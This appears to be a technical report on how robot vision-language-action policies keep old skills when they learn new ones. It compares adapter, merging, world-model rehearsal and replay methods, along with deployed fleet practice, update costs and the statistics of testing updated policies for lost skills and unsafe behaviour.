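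LiMoDE had an NBT of 5 on LIBERO-Object, 18 on Goal, and 14 on both Spatial and Long. Since neither the base policy nor the old experts changed, nearly all of this loss must come from the router's choices. Replay had a larger loss of 22 to 36 points. When Gu and Wang removed the penalty, success on new tasks fell by 3 to 4 points, but they do not report the effect on old tasks, which the penalty is meant to protect. On a physical arm, LiMoDE averaged 54% over five new tasks, compared with 19% for sequential fine-tuning. The trial has only one score per task, so it doesn't show whether LiMoDE learned the tasks better or retained them better.

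Storage grows with every task, which *SAMBAR* gives as a reason to prefer a single policy of fixed size. CLARE adds about 2% to the policy's size per task, so 40 tasks would add about 80%. A higher threshold γ slows this growth. In a ten-task test, raising γ from 0 to 20 cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16 but slightly lowered success. The growth never stops, because CLARE's rules require six adapters for the first task and at least one for each later task, for a minimum of 15 in that test.

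The number of discriminators grows regardless of the threshold, and they can be larger than the adapters. For one part of the policy on the physical robot, Römer and colleagues list 0.38 million parameters for adapters and 6.08 million for discriminators. The extra computing time is small, under 3 milliseconds per decision. LiMoDE takes 178 milliseconds, compared with 122 for the simpler adapter method it extends.

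### Averaging the old and new weights

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, avoid this growth by keeping one policy. Their method, RETAIN, fine-tunes the policy as usual and then takes a weighted average of the weights before and after:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

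The two-weight program shows why this can help. Its weights were (1, 0) before training on task B and (0.36, −0.48) afterwards. With α = 0.5, the merged weights are (0.68, −0.24), and both outputs are halfway between their old and new values, at 0.68 for A and 0.4 for B. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, merging removes three quarters of B's original loss but raises A's loss by only a quarter as much as the full update did. A robot's success rate may not follow the loss in this way, since a gripper that closes halfway between two correct positions may hold nothing.

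To add several tasks, RETAIN repeats the procedure:

$$\tilde\theta_n = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_{n-1} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft},n}.$$

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the previous merged policy, so the formula keeps a fraction α of each new change. Yadav and colleagues report that a policy can learn skills one after another this way without losing its general abilities.

The merging trials mainly concerned a new task under unfamiliar conditions. A physical arm learned to wipe a whiteboard and to put dishes in a drying rack from about 50 and 100 demonstrations, respectively, all recorded in one setting. It was then tested with different objects, backgrounds and camera views. Success in the new settings was about 40% higher on average with merging than with the best earlier fine-tuning method. Merging requires no extra training and adds no computing time while the robot is running.

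Merging requires a search for a good value of α. Yadav and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on their physical robots and kept the value that did best in one altered scene of the new task. This choice ignores old tasks, so an owner who wants to protect them would have to test them too. The best setting also varies between uses. Yadav and colleagues found that merging only the language part was often enough, whereas *Domain Arithmetic* (2026), which adapts policies from a single demonstration, used α values of 0.6 for the vision part, 0.4 for language and 0.2 for action.

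Hu and colleagues compared methods for reinforcement learning and found that policies learned less with RETAIN than with sequential fine-tuning. However, Yadav and colleagues designed RETAIN for fine-tuning on small sets of demonstrations, which causes far more forgetting than reinforcement learning does.

### Merging only compatible changes

Kefei Zhu, Lingyun Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMerge*, freeze the base policy and train a small separate network to correct its movements:

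$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(o) + 0.05\,R(o).$$

The output of $R$ lies between −1 and 1, so the correction stays small. The network learns by off-policy reinforcement learning from successes and failures, and each new task gets its own correction. The method then looks for an older correction that agrees with the new one. It feeds both the same 2,000 recorded observations, which produce pairs of corrections $u$ and $v$, and multiplies two averages:

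$$\text{score} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right) \times \text{mean}\left(\frac{2\min(\lVert u\rVert, \lVert v\rVert)}{\lVert u\rVert + \lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

If one correction always moves the hand 2 mm to the left and the other always moves it 1 mm to the left, the score is 1 × 0.67 = 0.67. If they move it in opposite directions, the score is −0.67. When the highest score is at least 0.5, the method merges the two networks and trains the merged network further on all the tasks it now handles. Otherwise it keeps the new correction separate.

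Their physical robot, an arm with a 16-joint hand, learned to pinch a cube and an apple and to grasp a steel cup and a plastic one. The two pinching corrections scored 0.81 against each other and were merged into one network. The steel cup correction scored 0.01 against that network and stayed separate. The plastic cup correction scored 0.50 against the steel cup one, just enough to merge them. The two resulting networks had a success rate of 72.5%, compared with 78.75% for four separate corrections. That difference is 5 attempts out of 80 and could be due to chance, but the benefit of having two fewer small networks is also modest.

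In simulation, merging seemed to improve the policy. With a small base policy on LIBERO-Object, average success rose from 36% before merging to 78% after merging and further training. Much of that gain may come from the further training, because no comparison gave the separate corrections the same amount. Success also depended on which corrections were merged. It reached only 21% when all of them were merged into one, and 40% when a vision-language model chose tasks that looked alike.

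ResMerge needs no new demonstrations, but after each merger the robot must practise the affected old tasks again, so the hotel would have to bring the cups back out. The base policy must also start with some ability at each task. In the tests on the physical robot, it had already trained on demonstrations of all four tasks.

### Imagining the old tasks

The method in *Dream to Remember* replaces old recordings with imagined ones. Its base policy turns random noise into a movement, so whoever chooses the noise also chooses the movement. Tharwat and colleagues freeze that policy and train a small steering module to choose the noise. They also use a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after a movement. For each new task, the method works as follows:

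1. Keep the first image of each old demonstration, 50 or 150 per task.
2. Start training a new steering module on the new task by reinforcement learning, inside the world model if its predictions are accurate enough and otherwise in the environment.
3. From the stored first images, let the world model imagine how the previous module would carry out the old tasks.
4. Penalise the new module wherever its choice of noise differs from the previous module's in those imagined scenes.
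5. Discard the previous module.

For a task that the base policy could already do without steering, the penalty keeps the noise close to its original random distribution.

Tharwat and colleagues trained policies on eight tasks in sequence for each of two simulators. For CALVIN, a tabletop with a drawer, a slider and lights, they did all the training in the world model. For LIBERO, they trained Pi0 on eight LIBERO-90 tasks in the simulator itself and used the world model only for rehearsal. Forgetting here is the percentage-point drop from a task's score when it was learned to its final score.

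| Method | CALVIN: final success | CALVIN: forgetting | LIBERO-90: final success | LIBERO-90: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 63.7 | 0 | 10.4 | 0 |
| LoRA, trained by reinforcement learning | 11.7 | 53.2 | 1.0 | 61.4 |
| Steering without rehearsal | 63.6 | 1.6 | 16.9 | 78.3 |
| Steering, rehearsal on first images only | 65.1 | 12.9 | 36.4 | 52.5 |
| Steering, rehearsal on stored attempts | 74.0 | 5.8 | 73.9 | 11.6 |
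| Dream to Remember | 74.8 | 5.7 | 74.9 | 8.3 |
| Separate steering module per task | 81.8 | 0 | 91.3 | 0 |

Imagined rehearsal worked about as well as stored attempts, while keeping about 400 images instead of 59,000 for the LIBERO-90 tasks. It also preserved Pi0's performance on the four LIBERO suites that Pi0 had trained on earlier. Without rehearsal, that performance fell by 31 points. Separate modules did even better, by 7 and 16 points, but they require someone to tell the robot which task it is doing.

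The world model's scenes were good enough for rehearsal even though they were not very accurate. Policies that copied real demonstrations of the LIBERO-90 tasks succeeded in 75% of attempts, while policies that copied the world model's versions of the same demonstrations succeeded in only 20%. Rehearsal still worked because the penalty only compares two modules in those scenes and doesn't reward movements that exploit the model's mistakes.

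Freezing the policy also helped preserve performance. When Tharwat and colleagues trained on one CALVIN task at a time, fine-tuning all the policy's weights lowered average success over the eight tasks by 44 points. Adding imagined rehearsal to fine-tuning cut that loss to 13 points, while steering the frozen policy with rehearsal raised the average by 1.6 points.

LoRA's collapse on CALVIN shows that on-policy reinforcement learning and LoRA are not enough to protect old skills. The CALVIN policy had much less pretraining than Hu and colleagues' VLA, which fits their view that a large pretrained model is also necessary. Training in an imperfect world model could also have contributed to the collapse.

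On a physical arm, the method improved three tasks learned in sequence (opening a drawer, moving a slider and switching on a light) by an average of 30 points. These gains lasted to the end of the sequence, whereas steering without rehearsal kept about half of its gains. All training took place in a world model built from six hours of recorded play and took about half an hour per task. The LIBERO experiments used a larger world model, and each task took eight hours. Generating the rehearsal scenes took another half hour on five processors. The LIBERO results come from one trained model per method, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

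### Keeping the meaning of old instructions

*Beyond Expert Replay* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied replay with only 100 stored moments per task and found that the robot may carry out a newer task instead of the one it was asked to do, which the paper calls instruction takeover. One policy first learned to put a bowl on the stove and later learned to put it on the cabinet. After the second task, when told to put the bowl on the stove, the policy put it on the cabinet in 47 of 50 attempts in one training run and 49 of 50 in another.

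More frequent replay did not fix this. The policy's output for the old instruction had hardly changed on the moments stored for replay, but on other moments from the same demonstrations it had changed 22 times as much in one run and 68 times as much in the other. The policy had evidently memorised its outputs for the stored images without keeping the connection between the instruction and the stove.

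Their remedy is cross-instruction anchoring:

1. Before training on a new task, freeze a copy of the current policy as a teacher.
2. Pick up to 1,000 moments from the new demonstrations and pair each with a random old instruction.
3. Compute the teacher's response to each pair.
4. Train the policy on the new demonstrations and the stored moments, and at the same time penalise it for departing from the teacher's responses.
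5. Discard the teacher and the pairs when training ends.

At the hotel, the teacher might receive an image of the cup rack with the instruction to stack bowls. The teacher's response may not be useful in that scene, but training the policy to match it stops the policy from learning to hang cups in response to every instruction.

The table shows the final success rate, averaged over LIBERO-Goal, Object and Spatial. Each policy stored 100 moments per task.

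| Policy | Replay | Replay with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| QwenVLA | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 72.5 | 92.6 |

Chen and colleagues also tried other additions to replay on QwenVLA. EWC, which had barely helped on its own in earlier experiments, raised the average to 65.9%. Info-VLA, a method that tries to preserve links between images, words and movements, reached only 53.8%, a gain of about 1 point. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026), by the method's inventors, had reported gains of about 6 to 9% over replay. The two trials used different policies and task schedules, and Chen and colleagues had to adapt Info-VLA to their setup. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about any method that only its inventors have tested.

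On a physical arm, the policy learned to put an orange on a cutting board, then move sliced starfruit to a plate, then put an orange in a bowl. After the third task, the policy trained with replay alone succeeded at the first task in 4 of 20 attempts, and in 12 of the 20 it moved the orange towards the bowl. With anchoring, it succeeded in 19 of 20. Average success across the three tasks was 92% with anchoring and 60% with replay alone.

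Anchoring still needs old data to work well. With no stored moments, it raised final success on LIBERO-Goal from 8.8% to 21.6% in a single run, which is still very low. It also makes each training step take 1.7 times as long. Storing 1,000 moments per task instead of 100 would have taken 2.7 GB by the end of the sequence, so an owner who is allowed to keep the recordings can simply keep more of them. Anchoring is most useful where privacy rules or lost files make that impossible. Each teacher comes from the previous update, so mistakes in old skills may pass from one version to the next.

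### Adapting without changing the weights

A robot can also improve while all its weights stay fixed. Tharwat and colleagues tested a method that samples 25 possible movements from the frozen policy, predicts the outcome of each and carries out one of the ten most promising. This method can't cause forgetting, but it raised success on CALVIN only from 63.7% to 65.1%, because it can choose only among movements the policy already proposes.

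Another approach gives a general-purpose model examples or written notes along with its instruction. *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) presents LEXP, software that plans a task, draws lessons from the robot's attempts and supplies them to the model in later attempts. LEXP succeeded in 23 of 36 attempts, three on each of 12 physical tasks. Astra, the model it used, succeeded in 19 with memory alone and in 2 on its own. On three of the tasks, removing the planning lowered LEXP's successes from 7 of 9 attempts to 4, and removing the retained lessons lowered them to 3. LEXP clearly improved on the model alone, but the difference between its 23 successes and the 19 with memory alone could easily be chance.

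Keeping the weights fixed prevents the kind of forgetting this report has described so far, and an owner can delete a bad note far more easily than undo a bad update. But new notes can still change behaviour on old tasks. As notes accumulate, the software has to select which ones to supply, and a note about glasses could make the robot handle cups badly, much as a wrongly chosen adapter would. The LEXP results measure how much the lessons help, but not whether later lessons harm earlier tasks. Written advice is also unlikely to enable the model to make a fine movement that it cannot already make.

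### The methods side by side

The table compares what each method needs. "Old data" means recordings or images from earlier tasks.

| Method | What stays frozen | What it stores | Needs old data? | Tried on a physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | Base policy and old adapters | Adapters and discriminators, growing with each task | No | Yes, five tasks |
| LiMoDE | Base policy and old experts | One expert per task, plus router records | Router records only | Yes, five new tasks |
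| RETAIN | Nothing | One merged policy | No, but it can use pretraining data | Yes, two tasks |
| ResMerge | Base policy | One correction per group of compatible tasks | No, but the robot must practise old tasks again after a merger | Yes, four tasks |
| Dream to Remember | Base policy and world model | One steering module and the first images of old demonstrations | First images only | Yes, three tasks |
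| Cross-instruction anchoring | Only a temporary teacher | One policy and 100 moments per task | Yes, a little | Yes, three tasks |
| LEXP | All weights | Written lessons | Lessons only | Yes, 12 tasks |

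## Robots at work: how policies are updated and what each update costs

Google's waste-sorting robots, the University of Texas at Austin's Sirius systems, and Physical Intelligence's coffee-making robots all kept learning while they did useful work. Their developers kept the old recordings and trained on them again at every update, instead of relying on plain sequential fine-tuning, which caused heavy forgetting in the laboratory. Retraining on old recordings helps the robots keep their earlier skills, but training takes longer as the recordings accumulate.

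### Sorting waste in three office buildings

Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, describe 23 mobile robots that served 30 waste stations in three office buildings. People often threw things into the wrong bin, and the robots moved them to the right one. The policy learned through an extended version of QT-Opt, the off-policy method that Julian and colleagues used for grasping. The team updated it in weekly batches:

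1. The robots work with the current policy for a week and record every attempt.
2. People look at images of each attempt and mark whether the robot sorted an object. This label is the reward.
3. A new policy trains on all the data so far, with real and simulated attempts in equal parts.
4. An automatic measure, computed on recordings kept out of training, picks the most promising checkpoint.
5. In the team's controlled experiments, the new policy collects the next batch only if it performs better than the old one.

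The last step is closer to an approval rule than anything in the other projects. But it compares overall performance, so a policy that improved with cans but worsened with cups could still pass.

Only about 6% of the robots' attempts came from useful work in the offices. The robots made about 32,500 attempts there and 540,000 in "robot classrooms", where 20 of them practised at stations that staff kept reshuffling. Waste arrived in the offices too slowly and unevenly to keep the robots busy.

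The office results can't show whether an update made the policy worse at anything. The robots cut the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two early deployments, though the 53% comes from only 15 station visits, and by 39% in the last one. Herzog and colleagues attribute the fall to more varied waste as people returned to the offices after the pandemic's quietest months. This is plausible, but a worse policy could also have lowered the figure. The classroom tests avoided this problem by using nine fixed scenes, and performance there rose steadily with more data.

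Those scenes test only sorting. Earlier in the project, the policy had trained on 15 tasks, ranging from picking up any object to sorting, because success at the easy ones helped it get started on the hard ones. The team then trained it on sorting alone and had little reason to check whether it could still pick up a compostable item on request, since nobody in the offices would ask it to.

### Learning from corrections

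With Sirius, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever it seems about to fail. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) updated the policy each time the corrections amounted to a third of the original demonstration data. A robot that fails often therefore gets its next update sooner. The robot keeps working with the current policy while the next one trains, so training causes no downtime.

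Each new policy trains from scratch on all the data except the 15 movements before each takeover, about two seconds' worth, which the software treats as mistakes. The software weights the corrections so that they make up half of the training.

The team also tested which recordings an owner could throw away. In two simulated tasks, they capped the store at 500 attempts, which was 15% of the recordings for one task and 30% for the other. Of five rules for discarding attempts, only discarding those with the fewest corrections first did as well as keeping everything. Training also converged twice as fast with the smaller store.

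That rule could do harm in a robot with several tasks. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, such as inserting gears or packing coffee pods. If the hotel's robot stacked bowls perfectly, nobody would correct it, and the rule would first delete the bowl recordings needed for replay to protect that skill. A minimum quota for each task would avoid the problem.

A later version, Sirius-Fleet, trains one policy for many tasks and does not need constant supervision. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added software that predicts what the cameras will see next and calls a person if the robot seems likely to fail or the scene looks unfamiliar. They tested the system on ten physical tasks, starting with 30 demonstrations of each. In every round, the robot made 60 attempts per task, then the team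 went back to the initial policy and fine-tuned it on all the data collected so far.

They also retested every task after each round and reported each task's success rate. On the physical tasks, the policy's average success without help rose by 45% over three rounds. In simulation, success improved on most but not all of the 12 tasks, which an average would have hidden. However, every task received new data in every round, so the results don't show what happens to a skill the robot has stopped practising, which is the usual situation in a forgetting experiment.

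To reduce supervision, the software makes the alarm least sensitive on tasks the robot does well. If an update then damages one of those skills, the alarm may be slow to detect the forgetting.

Many such projects track how often people have to step in. *ARMADA* (2025), which describes another system with automatic failure detection, reports that the system's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA started from a higher rate. An operator can record this figure with almost no effort. But it covers only the tasks the robot was doing at the time, and it also falls when a supervisor steps in too late. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that fewer interventions can save money, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

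### Starting again from the pretrained model

Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model (VLA) $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained it with RECAP, a method that improves the policy on one task at a time. The robot attempts the task, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

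A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose its estimate is 200 steps, and 50 steps later it is 120. The robot has come 80 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so those movements have an advantage of 30. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a text label that marks whether each movement's advantage exceeded a threshold. Human corrections always get the positive label. During deployment, the policy receives the positive label in its input, which steers it towards the better movements.

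Each round starts from the pretrained checkpoint and uses all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds, though they think continuing from the last version might also work. One round was often enough for a significant improvement. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops, follows the same rule and restarts both networks from their pretrained checkpoints.

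Every version is therefore one round of fine-tuning away from the pretrained model, however many versions came before it, so damage to the weights can't accumulate. Bad data can still accumulate, because it stays in the training set until someone finds and removes it.

RECAP's rounds produce a specialist policy. The pretrained model can do many more tasks than the laundry, coffee and box tasks in Amin and colleagues' evaluation, but losing those other skills would probably not matter to a café that only needs the robot to make espresso. A hotel that needs one robot with several skills would have to switch between specialists or train a single policy on all the data together. Amin and colleagues also describe the second option, training a final generalist from scratch.

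### Who releases an update, and what they check

Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing new weights from activating them on a robot. For example, a manufacturer could test and release a new version on Monday, and the hotel could activate it on Thursday after trying it with its own cups. In the research projects, the same team trained the policy, released it and ran the robots, so no outside approval was needed.

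| Project | What triggered an update | What the new version trained on | Rule for accepting it | What the team retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sorting | A week of new data | All data so far | Better performance than the last version, in controlled experiments | Sorting, in fixed scenes |
| Sirius | Corrections equal to a third of the demonstration data | All data so far, from fresh weights | None in the algorithm, but a person watched every attempt | The policy's only task |
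| Sirius-Fleet | 60 attempts per physical task | All data so far, from the initial policy | None in the procedure, but an alarm could call a person | All ten physical tasks |
| $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ | A batch of attempts and corrections | All data for the task, from the pretrained model | None in the algorithm | The specialist's own task |

None of these projects published how much adding a task reduced performance on each earlier one, because no team kept adding tasks to a policy that already had others. The task-by-task results from Sirius-Fleet come closest. Research papers also can't show what a company measures before it updates its customers' robots, so a buyer would have to ask the supplier for the success rate on every old task before and after each update.

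### What one update costs

Updating a robot that learns by copying people takes a lot of an operator's time. Zhu and colleagues recorded 300 to 500 demonstrations per task. If each took a minute, including putting the objects back, a new task would occupy an operator and the robot for five to eight hours. Sirius-Fleet needed only 30 demonstrations per task at the start, but it then needed 60 attempts per task in every round, and a person had to supervise the whole first round.

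A robot that learns by practice needs more attempts. Julian and colleagues adapted their grasping policy with at most 800 grasps per change, or about eight robot hours, but the policy could already grasp. In simulation, Hu and colleagues' VLA made about 51,000 attempts to improve at five tasks. The waste-sorting fleet made 572,500 attempts in about 9,500 robot hours, or about one a minute. At that rate, 51,000 attempts would take one robot about five weeks of nonstop operation, or 20 robots just under two days.

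Large amounts of practice improve a policy, but slowly. A version of the waste-sorting policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the misplaced objects, while the policy trained with all the real data sorted 84%. Unlike a hotel with a single robot, a fleet owner can spread the cost of that 17-point gain over many robots.

Practice also requires human labour. People judged every one of the fleet's attempts, which would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, at five seconds each. Sirius requires somebody to watch the robot all the time, so a hotel would save little labour until the policy was good enough to work alone. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, calls it untenable for people to correct a robot through every new task until it is reliable. Vedder expects developers to rebuild real scenes in a simulator and let the policy practise there, which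 would replace much of the human labour with computation. Somebody would still have to build a good enough simulation of each new task.

Storage is a small burden by comparison, although Zhu and colleagues list its growth as a drawback of replay. Their 4,000 demonstrations, each with video from four cameras, take up 35 GB, or less than 9 MB apiece. At that rate, 100 tasks with 500 demonstrations each would need about 440 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, so privacy is a better reason than disk space to delete recordings.

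Downtime comes mostly from recording, practice and testing, because training can run on other computers while the robot works. In each round of Sirius-Fleet on the physical robots, 200 test attempts followed 600 working attempts, so testing made up a quarter of all attempts. Owners need more test attempts to detect smaller drops in performance.

### Ten tasks, with and without full retraining

The computation depends on what the owner does with the old data. Suppose the hotel's robot learns ten tasks, one after another, with the settings of Zhu and colleagues. The first task takes 4,000 steps and each later one 5,000, replay included:

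$$4{,}000 + 9 \times 5{,}000 = 49{,}000.$$

Full retraining from the factory policy at every arrival costs far more. The calculation below assumes that every task needs 4,000 steps each time, whether the policy trains on it alone or with others:

$$4{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 220{,}000.$$

Other schedules fall in between or cost even less.

| Schedule | Steps when the tenth task arrives | Steps for all ten tasks |
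|---|---|---|
| Replay in a fifth of the steps | 5,000 | 49,000 |
| Replay in 30% of the steps | 5,714 | 55,426 |
| Replay, with full retraining at the fifth and tenth tasks | 40,000 | 99,000 |
| Full retraining at every task | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| One joint run after all ten tasks have arrived | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The row with 30% replay is more realistic for a varied set of tasks. When Zhu and colleagues trained on all ten tasks in sequence, using replay in a fifth of the steps left the two-armed skills badly damaged. After they raised the share to 30% and drew two-armed recordings twice as often as one-armed ones, the average loss on old tasks was 2.7 points. They keep 4,000 steps on new data, so each later task takes 4,000/0.7 ≈ 5,714 steps.

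The number of steps replay saves also depends on how many joint training is assumed to need. Tasks that share movements might need fewer steps when a policy learns them together. But to match the 49,000 steps, full retraining could use only about 890 per task. That seems unlikely to be enough, since joint training scored lower than replay in Zhu and colleagues' tests even with more than five times as many.

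Whether 220,000 steps is too many depends on the size of the operation. Suppose a step takes four seconds on eight graphics processors, the number Zhu and colleagues used, and each processor costs three dollars an hour. The tenth update would take under six hours and cost about 130 dollars with replay, compared with almost two days and about 1,070 dollars with full retraining. The extra 900 dollars or so is small compared with the price of a robot arm, so I think Zhu and colleagues' description of periodic full retraining as "computationally prohibitive" is too strong for a hotel with ten tasks. It fits a manufacturer with 100 tasks better, since each full retraining would take 400,000 steps, or more than 18 days on the same processors.

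Full retraining is better when several tasks arrive at once or the owner can wait. A single joint run on ten tasks takes 40,000 steps, fewer than ten separate updates with replay would take. Full retraining also makes sense after a change that affects every task, such as a new base model from the manufacturer or a new scale for the movements, because the old checkpoints are then of little use and the skills have to be rebuilt.

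An owner may also need to undo the effects of earlier training. If a careless operator recorded 50 demonstrations in which the gripper swings close to people's hands, the owner can remove their effect by retraining from the factory policy without them. Deleting them from the replay store is not enough, because the current weights were already trained on them. Retraining from the factory policy can also restore old skills that have worsened because the replay store held too few recordings of them. Full retraining needs all the original recordings, so an owner who updates with replay should still keep a complete copy elsewhere.

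## Testing an updated policy for lost skills and unsafe behaviour

Before a robot starts using an updated policy, someone has to check that it can still do the old tasks and that it does them safely. A reliable check takes far more trials than most robot studies run, and the number needed grows with every task the robot learns.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the hotel's updated robot hangs 50 cups in a row without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, a run of $n$ successes has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run:

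$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 50 attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%. The rule of three, $3/n$, approximates it as 6%. A robot that handles 200 cups a day could therefore still drop 11 or 12 of them daily, even with no failures in the test. A single failure in the 50 attempts raises the bound to 9.1%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

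Comparing two versions takes more work, because chance affects both scores. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of attempts needed with each version is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\ \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (counting apparent gains as well as losses), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430 attempts per version, while detecting a fall from 95% to 75% takes about 46. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of attempts in robotics at 10 to 60. With 50 attempts per version, a test would miss the fall from 95% to 90% more than four times out of five, even though the failure rate would have doubled.

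### The burden of many tasks

If an owner tests 20 tasks that an update has not changed, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tasks, so each test uses the 0.25% level. Detecting the same five-point fall then takes about 820 attempts per task with each version. Retesting only the tasks that raise an alarm, with fresh attempts, needs fewer attempts overall and lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to about 5%. However, a real fall must then show up in both tests, which reduces the chance of detecting it from 80% to 64%.

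Testing also takes longer as the robot learns more tasks. Suppose the hotel adds ten tasks, one per update, and tests every task learned so far after each update. Even without a correction, this requires 430 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or about 23,700 attempts. At one a minute, they would occupy the robot for more than 16 days, whereas training all ten updates with replay would take only about 54 hours at four seconds per step. This count also assumes that the older versions' scores are on file and still valid. If staff have replaced a lamp since those tests, the old version needs retesting too, or the lamp's effect will look like forgetting.

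A test may find no significant difference only because it was too small, so that result does not prove that a skill has survived. Under a stricter rule, the owner assumes that the success rate has fallen by at least five percentage points until the data rule this out. If both versions truly succeed in 95% of attempts, about 235 attempts with each version give a task an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level. However, all 20 tasks would then pass only about 1% of the time, so the owner would reject nearly every harmless update. Raising the chance that all 20 pass to 95% takes about 750 attempts per task with each version.

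Small losses can also add up. If each update lowers a skill's success rate by two percentage points, nine updates take it from 95% to 77%, and comparing each version only with the previous one would probably never reveal the decline. The waste-sorting team's rule of comparing each policy with its predecessor has this weakness. An owner should also compare every new version with a fixed reference, such as the version that first learned the task.

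### Getting more from each attempt

One way to save attempts is to start both versions from the same arrangement of objects and compare the results pair by pair. If only one version succeeds in a share $d$ of the pairs, and the success rates differ by $\delta$, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n = 7.85\ \frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If the two versions' outcomes are unrelated, a fall from 95% to 90% gives $d = 0.14$, where $d$ is the share of pairs in which only one version succeeds, and the test again needs about 430 pairs. If the new version fails in every arrangement where the old one failed, plus another 5% of arrangements, then $d = 0.05$ and about 150 pairs are enough. On a real robot, the reduction in trials from pairing would probably fall between these extremes, because the same policy can succeed on one trial and fail on another from the same starting position.

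Testing can also stop as soon as the answer is clear. This requires a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the results. With an ordinary statistical test, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one training run on folding a towel, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 attempts. Their sequential test, STEP, would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 attempts with each. On putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of attempts, and STEP was still inconclusive after 100 attempts with each. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate that detecting differences of this size would take about 500 attempts.

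Sequential tests save the most trials when an update has clearly made the policy worse. If the update has done no harm, a test for differences usually runs to its maximum number of trials. Sequential tests are therefore good for rejecting a bad version early but less useful for approving a good one.

Partial credit can speed up the decision. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, a sequential test that works like a series of bets. Adapted to look for lost skill, it starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each pair of attempts by

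$$1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}}),$$

where the scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1, and $\xi$, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier results. If the new version is no worse, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 counts as evidence of a loss. With $\xi = 0.5$, a pair in which the old version finishes the task and the new one gets halfway multiplies the stake by 1.25, and 14 such pairs in a row would settle the matter. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer attempts than fixed-size tests. Because partial credit can hide failed attempts, an owner should test the success rate as well.

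Simulation makes it easy to run many attempts, but Snyder, Badithela and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy because simulated and physical robots behave differently. It can sensibly be used to decide where physical attempts are most needed. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a method for ranking several policies that focuses testing on the ones that are hardest to tell apart. The method can start from a prior ranking, which could come from simulation. If that ranking is wrong, the method needs more attempts, but its result is still valid. It needed up to 50% fewer physical attempts than other rigorous methods.

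These guarantees apply only to the conditions tested. Ruiz and colleagues' policy kept its scores in ordinary scenes but lost most of them in altered ones, so no number of attempts under the original lighting would have revealed the loss.

### Success is not safe conduct

A robot can put a bowl in the right place and knock over a glass on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored attempts on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. An attempt counts as unsafe if it breaks any applicable limit, such as 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of movement by an object the robot should leave alone, or 15° of tilt while carrying something. The tilt limit does not apply when the task requires tilting, as in putting a bottle in a wine rack.

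Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO attempts, yet between 18% and 28% of their attempts were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the *successful* attempts broke a limit. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but it behaved safely in 72.0% of attempts, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA. Although these are different policies rather than successive versions of one, an owner who looked only at success would approve an update that raised the success rate and reduced safety in the same way.

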